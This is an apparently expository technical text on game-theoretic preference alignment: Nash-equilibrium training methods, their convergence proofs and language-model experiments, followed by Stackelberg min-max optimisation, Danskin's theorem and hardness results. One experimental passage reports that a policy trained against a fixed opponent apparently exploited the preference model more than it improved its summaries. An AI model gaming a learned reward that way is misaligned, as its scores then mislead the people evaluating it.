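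Preferences may also be less cyclic than the worst case. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure the remainder left when the pairwise payoffs are approximated by a sum of one function of each response, such as a difference of two scores. In the example, the best-fitting scores leave a cyclic margin of 1/6 on every pair, while the largest margin is 1/4. Koriyama and Liang prove that a mirror-descent method converges exponentially at a rate set by the remainder instead of the full payoffs, though the step size must take the remainder into account. If the remainder is zero, the penalised game has the same solution as RLHF.

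Koriyama and Liang also study what happens when each round solves exactly for the best response to the previous round's policy. The first round is then RLHF, where each response's reward is its average win rate against the reference. In the example with β = 0.1, the first round produces (0.37, 0.44, 0.19) and puts B first, as the reward model did. The second round produces (0.53, 0.31, 0.16) and puts A first. For weakly cyclic preferences, they show that two rounds capture the main effect of the cycles, which is useful when each round means training a large model.

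### Solving a sequence of easier games

A strong penalty makes a game easy to solve but moves its solution. Proximal-point methods centre the penalty on the latest policy, solve the resulting game, move the centre to that solution, and repeat. In the xy game with a penalty of strength τ centred on (x₀, y₀), the solution satisfies x = x₀ + y/τ and y = y₀ − x/τ. Each move multiplies the centre's distance from the original game's solution, (0, 0), by τ/√(1 + τ²), which is about 0.1 at τ = 0.1. The centres therefore converge to the original solution even though every subgame includes the penalty.

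*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to reach the original Nash equilibrium. Within each subgame, an update balances the win rate against two divergences, one from the current policy and one from the reference, which acts as a magnet. If η is at most β/L², where L limits how fast the win rates change with the policies, the divergence from the subgame's equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ηβ) per step, the same dependence on the penalty as in the xy game. When the reference then moves to that equilibrium, the new subgame's equilibrium is strictly closer to the original one. Wang and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges to the original equilibrium, but they don't give a rate for how many times the reference must move.

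Their implementation differs from the theorem in a way that matters. During each block of training, the opponent is the old reference instead of the current policy, and at the end of the block both move to the current policy. Solving such a block exactly gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(J(y, π_old)/β),

which is a multiplicative-weights step of size 1/β. Stopping the block early gives the same step with a smaller size. In the three-response example either version would drift away from the Nash mixture. In the xy game with τ = 0.1, the exact version multiplies the distance by about 10, whereas the theorem's version divides it by about 10. The convergence proof therefore does not cover the algorithm that trained the language models.

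Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use proximal subgames for a different purpose, which is to find the equilibrium of the penalised game with a fixed reference. They allow policies with general parameters. They begin with plain self-play, in which the policy follows the gradient of its payoff against its current self. Every step also moves the opponent, which can undo some of the gain. They bound this loss by half the product of the size of the policy's move and the policy's distance from its best response, both measured by total absolute difference in probability. Both factors shrink near the equilibrium, so a strong enough penalty lets the gain outweigh the loss.

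The resulting condition is βm ≥ G², where G bounds how far a change in the parameters moves the policy and m is the constant of a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Under this condition, self-play with exact gradients converges linearly in the last iterate. With sampled comparisons, the proof also needs batches that grow during training. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition on β is necessary or an artefact of the proof, since similar algorithms that work directly on probabilities don't need it.

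The proximal version removes the condition. It keeps the penalty towards the reference and adds a penalty of strength β/s towards the previous policy, where s is the proximal step size. The inner game then has a total penalty of β(1 + 1/s), which is large enough for self-play to converge if s is small. Each outer step divides the divergence from π_β by at least 1 + s/2, until it reaches a level set by the errors in solving the inner games. With s = 0.1, the inner penalty is 11β, but the bound guarantees a 100-fold reduction in the divergence only after 95 outer steps. For a tabular softmax policy without prompts, the whole method needs on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons to come within ε of equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors.

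This is the only one of these proofs that is not limited to policies with one adjustable number per response. Its conditions hold for tabular softmax policies and for certain parametrisations that can represent the needed policy changes well, but nobody has verified them for a transformer. The practical algorithm, Nash Prox, also replaces the separate outer steps with a target model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's, so it only approximates the algorithm that the proof covers.

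### Reaching the original equilibrium without a penalty

EGPO can approach the original equilibrium if β is small enough. For a target error ε, Zhou and colleagues set β = ε/(4 log|Y|), and EGPO then needs on the order of 1/(ηε) steps. The error is the duality gap, which for a single policy is twice the amount by which its best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. ε has to be fixed in advance, and running longer does not guarantee a smaller error. Cai and colleagues object to guarantees for learning in games that cover only the end of a run of known length, because any method with a good average iterate can meet them by outputting that average at the last step.

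Their own method, A2L, turns average iterates into last iterates at every step. Each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm in the background, which proposes a strategy xₜ, but actually plays the average of all proposals so far. The algorithm needs to know how each option would have done against the opponent's proposal, which the opponent never played. Because payoffs are linear, the player can recover this. If ūₜ lists the payoffs against the opponent's average, then

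uₜ = t·ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁)

lists the payoffs against the latest proposal. The background run therefore proceeds exactly as if both players had played their proposals, and the strategies actually played are its average iterates. With an optimistic version of multiplicative weights as the background algorithm, the error after T steps is of order log(d)/T, where d is the number of options.

A2L depends on linearity, so it does not apply directly to a game with KL penalties. It also requires playing an average of probabilities, which for a neural network requires storing checkpoints, something last-iterate methods were meant to avoid.

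Like EGPO, the optimistic method takes a trial step, but it reuses the win rates from the previous trial, so each update evaluates them only once. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, even without a penalty, its last iterate converges linearly to a Nash equilibrium of the original game after an initial period. During that period, a response's probability may have to grow exponentially from a tiny value before the policy can settle.

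Their theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. The cyclic example satisfies this, with a smallest probability of 0.2. Language models are far from satisfying it, because every response in such an equilibrium ties with the equilibrium policy, so even a string of random characters would have to win half its comparisons against that policy. The bounds on the rate and on the initial period also worsen as the smallest probability falls. Chen and colleagues tested the method on random games with 10 options for tabular policies and 100 for neural ones, and say they lacked the resources to fine-tune a language model.

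Results from 2026 drop the full-support assumption for matrix games. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the last iterate of a regret-matching algorithm converges linearly to a single Nash equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game. The algorithm uses no restarts, penalty or step size, but it stores how much each option would have gained over the whole run, which is practical for a table of options but not for the set of all possible texts. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) uses the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older model of evolutionary adaptation, to obtain last-iterate convergence without regularisation.

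Most of these results assume that each player observes the payoff of every option. Preference training reveals only the outcomes of sampled comparisons, which is closer to bandit feedback, where each player sees only the payoff of the option it chose. With bandit feedback, the error of Cai and colleagues' algorithm after T rounds falls like T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reduces that factor to 16 and allows more general sets of strategies.

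| Method | Equilibrium | Rate with exact updates | Policies in the proof | Iterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | Original | Error of order 1/√T | Tabular | Average |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Divergence of order 1/T | Tabular | Last |
| EGPO | Penalised | Divergence falls by 1 − ηβ per step | Tabular softmax | Last |
| MPO | Original, through penalised subgames | Linear in each subgame, no overall rate | Tabular | Last |
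| Self-play gradient | Penalised, if βm ≥ G² | Linear | Parametrised, with conditions | Last |
| Proximal self-play (basis of Nash Prox) | Penalised | Linear in outer steps, up to inner error | Parametrised, with conditions | Last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original, if one has full support | Linear after an initial period | Tabular softmax | Last |
| A2L | Original | Error of order 1/T | Tabular | Last, equal to a background average |

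### What happens with language models

Experiments on language models use sampled comparisons instead of exact win rates, and neural networks instead of tables. Researchers report win rates against a few chosen models rather than the duality gap, because computing the gap would require finding the best possible opponent.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset and used another model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. Nash-MD, with a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy in the opponent's mixture, beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons and plain self-play in 59.2%. Self-play roughly tied with RLHF, winning 48.9%. A model trained only to beat the initial model did so in 94.3% of comparisons, but Nash-MD beat the initial model in 98.2% and beat the model trained against it in 83.7%. Training against a fixed opponent seems to have exploited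 the preference model used in training more than it improved the summaries. Munos and colleagues caution against reading the RLHF comparison as a ranking, because Nash-MD learned from a preference model and RLHF from a reward model.

They also compared the last policy with the averaged policy for a variant whose opponent is a moving average of past models. In PaLM 2's comparisons, the averaged policy beat the last one 48.0% of the time with one averaging rate and 65.9% with a slower one. So averaging parameters can help in practice, even though the theory concerns averages of probabilities.

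Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, using another Gemma-2-2B as the true preference for both training and scoring. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 71.9% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 50.6% to 53.1% of the time, depending on the checkpoints. The gap between two implementations of Nash-MD was much larger. The one that followed the gradient of a squared loss on pairs of responses won about 70% of its comparisons with the one that used a policy gradient. The method of turning a tabular update into neural training therefore mattered more than the choice among the three algorithms.

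The neural version of EGPO also departs from its theory. The exact version samples pairs uniformly from all responses, which would yield almost nothing but gibberish. The implementation instead samples from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. In the results, MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as non-transitive preferences, but the results still fit a consistent ranking, with MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference last. They conflict only with the stronger assumption that a single score per model determines the win rates.

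Wang and colleagues used MPO to train Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the final model to the initial one in 79.5% of cases and the initial one in 9.6%, with ties in the rest. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play produced a model that GPT-4o preferred in 30.1% of cases, compared with 15.7% for the initial model. Updating the reference also worked better than keeping it fixed. Gains in general ability were small, with four rounds raising Llama-3-8B's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 from 33.16 to 33.95.

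Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, using a 2-billion-parameter model to judge pairs during training and a separate 27-billion-parameter model to judge the results. Nash Prox beat the initial model in 94.3% of comparisons. It beat online IPO (plain self-play) in 56.3% and online DPO in 53.4%, both with margins of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. Online DPO also beat online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%, although it does not aim at a Nash equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues left out Nash-MD and EGPO because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. In a smaller synthetic game with neural policies, they found that EGPO's single look-ahead was not enough to stabilise training.

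Wang and colleagues regard the penalised equilibrium as a distortion of people's preferences. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, point out that the preference model is itself an approximation, and is least reliable on responses far from the reference. They add a choice of penalties to SPPO, a self-play method without one, and prove last-iterate convergence to the corresponding penalised equilibrium for tabular updates with η no larger than the penalty's strength. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B, from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2B. These gains support keeping some penalty when a learned model supplies the preferences, even if an algorithm could reach the unpenalised equilibrium exactly.

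## A faster adversary: how a Stackelberg formulation restores a single objective

In the flipped-label example, the opponent undid the policy's gains by changing the objective after every step. In a Stackelberg formulation, the policy is the leader and the opponent is the follower. The policy performs gradient ascent on its worst-case value V(π), which already includes the follower's best response and so depends only on the policy. If V is smooth and bounded above, the proof for a single policy applies to it unchanged.

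Gradient ascent on V requires its gradient, which is easier to compute than it looks. Every change in the policy also changes the follower's reply, but Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows that this second effect does not contribute to the gradient.

### Danskin's theorem

Let x be the leader's parameters and y the follower's choice from a set Y. Suppose that Y is closed, bounded and the same for every x, and that J and its gradient ∇ₓJ are continuous in x and y together. Then V has a slope in every direction v, namely

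V′(x; v) = min over y in Y*(x) of ∇ₓJ(x, y)·v,

where Y*(x) is the set of best responses to x. If there is only one best response y*, then V is differentiable at x and

∇V(x) = ∇ₓJ(x, y*).

The leader can therefore find the best response, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient.

The proof is short when the leader has one parameter and the best response is unique. Let the leader move from x to x + h, and let y_h be a best response after the move. At x + h the follower does at least as well with y_h as with y*, and at x it does at least as well with y* as with y_h. Hence

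J(x + h, y_h) − J(x, y_h) ≤ V(x + h) − V(x) ≤ J(x + h, y*) − J(x, y*).

We divide by h, which reverses the inequalities if h is negative. As h approaches 0, the right-hand side approaches the slope of J in x at (x, y*). The left-hand side equals the slope of J in x at (x', y_h) for some x' between x and x + h. Because Y is closed and bounded, and any limit of the y_h is a best response to x, y_h must approach y*, the only best response. Both bounds therefore approach the same slope.

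The two inequalities compare y* and y_h before and after the leader moves, so the follower must be allowed to choose either one at both points. This condition fails when the follower's allowed set changes with the leader's choice. *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2022) gives an example in which gradient descent-ascent then settles on the wrong point.

V can have a kink where the opponent's best response is not unique. If a share q of the labels is flipped, the DPO objective for a single margin m is J = log σ(m) − qm. An opponent that can choose q = 0.25 or q = 0.75 picks 0.75 when m is positive and 0.25 when m is negative. V therefore rises until m = 0, where its slope jumps from +0.25 to −0.25, and then falls.

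In the earlier run, the opponent best-responded before every policy step after the first, so the policy was following the slope of V. V still did not rise, because each step jumped across the kink, where the smoothness inequality fails. The run alternated between margins where V is −1.03, although V reaches −0.69 at m = 0.

A smaller step size would fix this, and so would giving the follower a unique best response. If the follower can choose any share q from 0.25 to 0.75, and we add a penalty of 2(q − ½)² to the payoff it minimises, then its only best response to a margin m between −1 and 1 is q = ½ + m/4. The slope of the new V changes at a rate of at most ½, so the ascent proof allows a step size of 2. Starting from m = 1, two steps bring the margin to about 0.000002. The penalty raises V by at most 0.125 and, in this example, does not move the maximiser.

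### A Stackelberg solution that is not a Nash equilibrium

Take the payoff

J(x, y) = x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2.

For a fixed x, this is a parabola in y with its minimum at y = −2x. Substituting gives

V(x) = x²/2 − 4x² + 2x² = −3x²/2,

so the leader should commit to x = 0, and the follower replies with y = 0. This pair is not a Nash equilibrium. If y stayed at 0, the payoff would be x²/2, and the leader would gain by moving in either direction. Only the follower's reply makes such a move unprofitable. Here y can be any number, so Y is not bounded, but the best response is unique and changes continuously, and Danskin's formula still holds. At y = −2x, the slope of J in x is x + 2y = −3x, which is the slope of V.

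Now let the follower take gradient steps instead of jumping to its best response, and let it move τ times as fast as the leader. In continuous time,

dx/dt = x + 2y,  dy/dt = −τ(2x + y).

A linear system with two variables returns to zero from every starting point exactly when its matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is 1 − τ and the determinant is 3τ, so the players converge exactly when τ is greater than 1. At τ = 1 they circle forever, and below 1 they diverge. As τ grows, the slower of the two decay rates approaches 3, the rate at which gradient ascent on V would converge.

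If the leader has a finite step size η and both players update simultaneously, the squared distance to the solution changes in the long run by an average factor of 1 − (τ − 1)η + 3τη² per step, for τ between about 0.07 and 14. At τ = 1, this factor exceeds one for every step size. The table lists the square root of this factor for η = 0.1.

| Follower's update | Long-run change in distance per step |
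|---|---|
| As fast as the leader | × 1.015 |
| Twice as fast | × 0.980 |
| Four times as fast | × 0.906 |
| Exact best response before each leader step | × 0.700 |

### Two step sizes

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, turn this idea into a general guarantee. They assume that the gradient of J changes at a rate of at most ℓ and that the follower's problem is strongly convex with curvature at least μ over a bounded convex set. They do not require the payoff to be concave for the leader. The follower's best response is then unique and moves at most κ times as far as the leader does, where κ = ℓ/μ is the condition number, and the gradient of V changes at a rate of at most 2κℓ.

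The follower doesn't need to reach its best response at every step. If it is a distance r away, the leader's gradient is wrong by at most ℓr. A leader step of size η ≤ 1/(2κℓ) then satisfies

V(xₜ₊₁) ≥ V(xₜ) + (η/2)‖∇V(xₜ)‖² − (η/2)ℓ²r².

The intermediate values of V cancel when these inequalities are added, as they did for one policy. The remaining step is to keep the lag r small on average.

By a rough calculation, the leader is slow enough if its step size η is well below 1/(κ²ℓ). A follower step of size 1/ℓ multiplies the lag by at most 1 − 1/κ, while a leader step along a gradient g moves the best response by at most κη‖g‖. If g changes slowly, the lag settles at no more than κ²η‖g‖. The error in the leader's gradient is then at most ℓκ²η‖g‖, a small fraction of ‖g‖.

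The theorem uses a follower step of 1/ℓ and a leader step of 1/(16(κ + 1)²ℓ). To find a point where the gradient of V has norm at most ε, it needs a number of gradient evaluations of order

(κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²)/ε²,

where Δ is the initial shortfall of V from its maximum and D is the diameter of the follower's set. Gradient ascent on a fixed objective needs on the order of ℓΔ/ε². With κ = 10, the prescribed follower step is 1,936 times the leader's. Putting the quadratic example's κ = 3 into the same formula gives 256, although any ratio above 1 is enough there in continuous time. The theorem has to cover the worst game with a given κ.

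With noisy gradients, the method needs on the order of κ³/ε⁴ gradient evaluations, and the proof requires batch sizes that grow like κ/ε². If the follower's problem is convex but not strongly convex, V may have kinks, and the bound with exact gradients rises to order 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64 instead of 4. The convergence guarantee is also weaker in that case, because the leader only comes close to a point where some generalised slope of V is small. At the kink in the flipped-label example, these slopes range from −0.25 to 0.25 and include zero.

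Adversarial preference data usually lead to this harder case. A payoff averaged over a distribution P is linear in P, and a Wasserstein ball contains every mixture of its distributions, so the follower's problem is convex if the ball stays fixed. However, the payoff has no curvature in P. A penalty on the follower, like the one on q above, can add curvature.

The theorem guarantees only that some step of the run reaches a nearly stationary point of V. Lin and colleagues' algorithm returns a random iterate. The follower may still be moving when the leader has almost stopped. A stationary point may be a minimum or a saddle point of V. The payoff g(x) + (y − x)²/2, for example, has V = g for any function g, so V can be as irregular as any single objective.

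In the special case where J is concave in x for every y, V is also concave, because a minimum of concave functions is concave. Every stationary point of V is then a global maximum. DPO meets this condition with a log-linear policy and a fixed set of allowed datasets, but generally not with a transformer. StackelbergGDA, the algorithm of Pásztor and colleagues, uses two step sizes for a pair of language-model policies.

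### Convergence nearby and convergence from anywhere

Gradient descent-ascent converges to a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium from nearby if the follower is fast enough. Suppose each player has one variable, and a, b and d are the second derivatives J_xx, J_xy and J_yy at a point where both slopes are zero. The Jacobian of the dynamics has trace a − τd and determinant τ(b² − ad), and the point attracts the players if the trace is negative and the determinant is positive. If d is positive, the follower is at a strict local minimum, and the curvature of V is a − b²/d, which is negative exactly when the determinant is positive. A strict local Stackelberg equilibrium therefore attracts the players for every τ above a/d. This threshold is 1 in the quadratic example and never exceeds κ, since a is at most ℓ and d is at least μ.

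Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove the general version for any number of variables. When the relevant curvature matrices are invertible, a point is stable for all ratios above some finite τ* if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium. Jin and colleagues had shown this for ratios that tend to infinity. Fiez and Ratliff also give a formula for τ*, but it uses the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which a developer doesn't know before training.

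If the ratio is too small, the players can also converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. With the payoff −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the trace is τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so players moving at the same speed (τ = 1) converge to (0, 0). This point isn't an equilibrium because when x = 0, the payoff is −y²/2, and y = 0 is the follower's worst choice. When τ > 2, (0, 0) is unstable. Fiez and Ratliff prove that every stable point that isn't a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium becomes unstable beyond some finite ratio.

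None of this covers a run that starts far from the equilibrium. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructs a smooth payoff on a square with a single stationary point, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each player's problem satisfies the PL condition, which is enough for a single player to converge. When both players move at equal speeds in continuous time, they converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium, but they circle it forever from a whole region of other starting points.

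A faster follower prevents such cycles only if it is fast enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (Ha, 2026) gives games in which the leader's worst-case value V is a quadratic with one peak and the follower's problem satisfies the PL condition, but the follower's lag keeps the leader moving around the peak at a distance. For every fixed ratio from 1 up to a constant times κ², there is such a game in which the gradient of V never becomes small, even with exact gradients and any nonincreasing step-size schedule.

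Raising the ratio far beyond κ² doesn't help either, because the leader then moves too slowly. Ha concludes that the best fixed ratio is of order κ², which gives a complexity of order κ²/ε² with exact gradients. Gradient noise of variance s² adds a term of order κ⁴s²/ε⁴. The followers' objectives in this proof satisfy the PL condition but are not strongly convex, so a smaller ratio might still be enough under Lin and colleagues' assumptions. Lin and colleagues cite a result that a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient for local convergence.

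Ha compares these bounds with that of Smoothed-AGDA, a 2022 method that needs on the order of κ/ε² exact gradients. That count matches a 2026 lower bound for all first-order methods. At κ = 100, Smoothed-AGDA needs about a hundredth as many gradients, ignoring constants.

### When the follower's problem is not convex

The results on two step sizes assume that the follower's problem is convex or satisfies the PL condition. Without such structure, even modest goals are hard to reach.

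A global equilibrium may not exist if the players cannot randomise. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example that amounts to the payoff −(x − y)², with both variables between 0 and 1. The leader wants to match the follower, the follower wants to avoid a match, and no pair of choices satisfies both. A leader that commits first should choose x = ½. The follower is then indifferent between y = 0 and y = 1, and V has a kink at its maximum of −¼. The paper also proves that deciding whether a game has even an approximate global Nash equilibrium without randomisation is NP-hard.

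They then consider a local target, a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a short distance. If that distance is short enough, such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution. Computing Nash equilibria in general games is another of these hardest problems, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. For algorithms that can only query J's value and gradient, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For a single objective, the number of queries needed to find an approximate local optimum is at most proportional to 1/ε.

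Their proof relied on joint constraints, which let each player's choice limit the other's. Four papers from 2026 give each player a separate, fixed set:

- In February, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved that the local problem remains PPAD-hard.
- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved an exponential lower bound on queries that depends on no unproven assumption.
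- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, extended PPAD-hardness to payoffs that are quadratic polynomials.
- In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) showed that some difficulty remains when each player has a single variable. Any deterministic algorithm then needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so each further digit of accuracy multiplies this lower bound by about 3.2.

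Bernasconi and Castiglioni attribute the gap between one-player and two-player problems to the lack of a function that measures progress, which is also the obstacle in the xy game. A Stackelberg formulation gives the leader such a function, V, but evaluating V requires solving the follower's problem to global optimality. If that problem is not convex, this can be as hard as any non-convex minimisation.

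The May paper notes that a local solution takes only polynomially many queries if the follower's problem is convex and the players' sets are separate. Finding one is therefore tractable when the adversary is a distribution chosen from a fixed convex set, but there is no such guarantee when it is a second language model trained through its parameters. These are worst-case results, and a particular training run may be much easier.

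### What the leader gains and what it pays

Developers also need V to monitor training, because the recorded payoff can mislead them. Suppose the quadratic example starts from x = 1 and y = 0, with η = 0.1 and a follower four times as fast as the leader. The payoff begins at 0.5, drops to −0.84 after one step and settles at 0, so the run seems to have made things worse. But V rises from −1.5 to 0 over the same run, after an initial dip to −1.82 that occurs because the follower hasn't yet reacted and the leader moves the wrong way.

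To measure V at a checkpoint, a developer has to solve the follower's problem for that policy. An imperfect adversary gives a value that is too high, since V is a minimum. If the follower's problem is strongly convex and none of its constraints bind, the follower's own gradient limits the error:

J(x, y) − V(x) ≤ ‖∇ᵧJ(x, y)‖² / (2μ).

In the quadratic example the two sides are equal.

By definition, V(π) is a lower bound on a policy's payoff against every allowed adversary. This holds for any policy, whether or not training has converged, and convergence only affects how high the bound is.

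The Stackelberg formulation requires extra computation, either to solve the follower's problem repeatedly or to run the leader slowly enough for the follower to keep up. The resulting policy also has a lower payoff in ordinary conditions. Suppose the share of flipped labels is between 10% and 40%. The cautious policy, which maximises V, has a margin of log 1.5, or about 0.41, while a policy trained on the assumption of 25% flips has a margin of 1.10. The cautious policy's worst payoff in this range is −0.673, which is 0.054 higher than the other policy's worst payoff of −0.727. If the true share is 25%, the cautious policy gets −0.612, which is 0.050 lower than the other policy's −0.562.

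With a wider range for the share, such as 25% to 75%, we can no longer tell from the data which answer most people prefer. V then peaks at m = 0, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

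## When the policy changes what the adversary may do

Danskin's theorem requires the follower's set of allowed moves to stay the same whatever the leader does. Suppose instead that the payoff is y, that the follower must keep y within ε of x, and that the leader chooses x between −1 and 1. The follower picks the lowest value allowed, y = x − ε, so

V(x) = x − ε,

and the leader should choose x = 1. But x does not appear in the payoff. A leader that holds y fixed and differentiates the payoff gets a slope of zero everywhere and never moves. Chu and colleagues create the same kind of coupling in SGPO, whose Wasserstein ball moves with the policy's margins.

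When the leader moves up, the follower's old reply is more than ε away, so it is no longer allowed. This raises the follower's lower limit, and the payoff rises with it.

If the payoff is instead y − x/2, the leader moves the wrong way. V(x) = x/2 − ε still peaks at x = 1, but the payoff's slope in x at fixed y is −½, so the leader ends up at x = −1, its worst choice.

### The multiplier term

To find the correct slope, write the follower's constraint as g(x, y) ≥ 0 and form the Lagrangian

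L(x, y, λ) = J(x, y) − λg(x, y), with λ ≥ 0.

At the follower's optimum, the multiplier λ is the rate at which V falls as the constraint loosens. Suppose that x and y are single numbers, that the constraint binds, and that the best response y*(x) changes smoothly. By the chain rule,

V′(x) = J_x + J_y · dy*/dx.

The slope of L in y is zero at the best response, so J_y = λg_y. The constraint keeps binding as x changes, so g_x + g_y · dy*/dx = 0. Together these give

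V′(x) = J_x − λg_x.

In the opening example, the binding constraint is g = y − x + ε ≥ 0. Both J_y and g_y are 1, so λ = 1, and g_x = −1. The payoff term contributes 0 to the slope of V and the multiplier term contributes 1, so the slope is 1. If the constraint doesn't bind or doesn't depend on x, the multiplier term is zero and the formula reduces to Danskin's.

*Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) extends this formula to points where V has a kink. At such points, several best responses or multipliers may be optimal, and every generalised slope of V is a weighted average of the corresponding Lagrangian slopes. The result assumes Slater's condition, that whatever the leader chooses, the follower has some move that satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. Without this condition, suitable multipliers may not exist.

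### When moving second is a disadvantage

One published example has the payoff y − x², up to a constant and the direction of y, where x and y both lie between −1 and 1 and y must be at least x. If the leader chooses x first, the follower minimizes the payoff by choosing y = x. The leader's payoff is then V(x) = x − x², which reaches its maximum of ¼ at x = ½.

If the follower commits first, the leader must choose x no larger than y. The follower commits to y = −1, which forces x = −1, and the payoff is −2. The leader does much worse by moving second, although moving second never hurts when each player chooses from a separate, fixed set. A shared constraint lets the first player limit the second player's choices to its own advantage.

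The minimax theorem therefore does not apply here. It guarantees that both orders of play give the same payoff if J is concave in the leader's choice and convex in the follower's, and if each player chooses from a fixed, bounded convex set. J meets both curvature conditions and the constraint is linear, but the follower's set changes with the leader's policy.

The coupling also makes equilibria harder to compute. *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints* (2021) proves that such problems are NP-hard in general, even when the payoff is strongly concave for the leader and strongly convex for the follower, which with fixed sets is among the easiest cases to solve. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (2025) notes that a single linear inequality is enough to make the problem NP-hard. For quadratic payoffs, *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization*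 (2026) computes a class of stationary points, in polynomial time when the follower's set is fixed.

In the example, a leader that ignores the multiplier follows the slope −2x toward x = 0, where V is 0. The multiplier is 1, so the correct slope is 1 − 2x. Following this slope with a step size of ¼ halves the distance to x = ½ at each step.

Goktas and Greenwald prove that gradient ascent with the multiplier term converges if V is concave, the follower's problem is convex and Slater's condition holds. If each step uses the follower's exact best response, the best iterate comes within δ of the optimum after on the order of 1/δ² steps, or 1/δ if V is strongly concave. If the follower instead has to find its response by gradient steps, the 1/δ² bound rises to order 1/δ³.

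The hardest assumption to satisfy is that V is concave. When the follower's constraint set is fixed, this follows from concavity of J in x, but not when the set depends on x. If the example's constraint is loosened to y ≥ x − 1, the follower can lower y to −1 for negative x, but only to x − 1 for positive x. Hence V(x) = max(x, 0) − 1 − x². The slope of V jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so V is not concave.

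In this game, plain gradient descent-ascent settles on the wrong point, x = 0, where V is −1; moving to x = ½ would raise it to −0.75. In their paper on gradient descent-ascent, Goktas and Greenwald also try learning the multiplier during training, with gradient steps on λ alongside those on x and y. Starting from zero, the run ends at the same wrong point for every choice of step sizes. At x = 0, the fixed limit y ≥ −1 and the coupled limit y ≥ x − 1 coincide. The fixed limit alone is enough to hold the follower in place, so λ can stay at zero, and the leader's gradient is then zero too.

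*A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of such a false stationary point. Three existing methods that treat the multiplier as an extra variable converged to it from some of the starting points tested.

Goktas and Greenwald's descent-ascent methods need on the order of 1/δ² steps and no inner loop if an oracle supplies the equilibrium's multipliers in advance. The guarantee covers the average iterate if the payoff is strictly convex for the follower, and otherwise only the expected payoff of a randomly chosen iterate. Both bounds measure how close the payoff is to its equilibrium value, which pairs that are not equilibria can also attain. A formula gives the multipliers for some economic markets, but a method for general use would have to compute them.

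### Data that react to the model

Data can also change in response to a model without being adversarial. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions influence the data this way. Online DPO has a similar feedback loop.

The usual remedy is retraining, which fits a new model to the data the previous one produced. If retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, meaning that no other model does better on the data the final model produces. An optimal point is a model with the best payoff when each model is judged on the data it produces. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates stable points to Nash equilibria and optimal points to Stackelberg equilibria.

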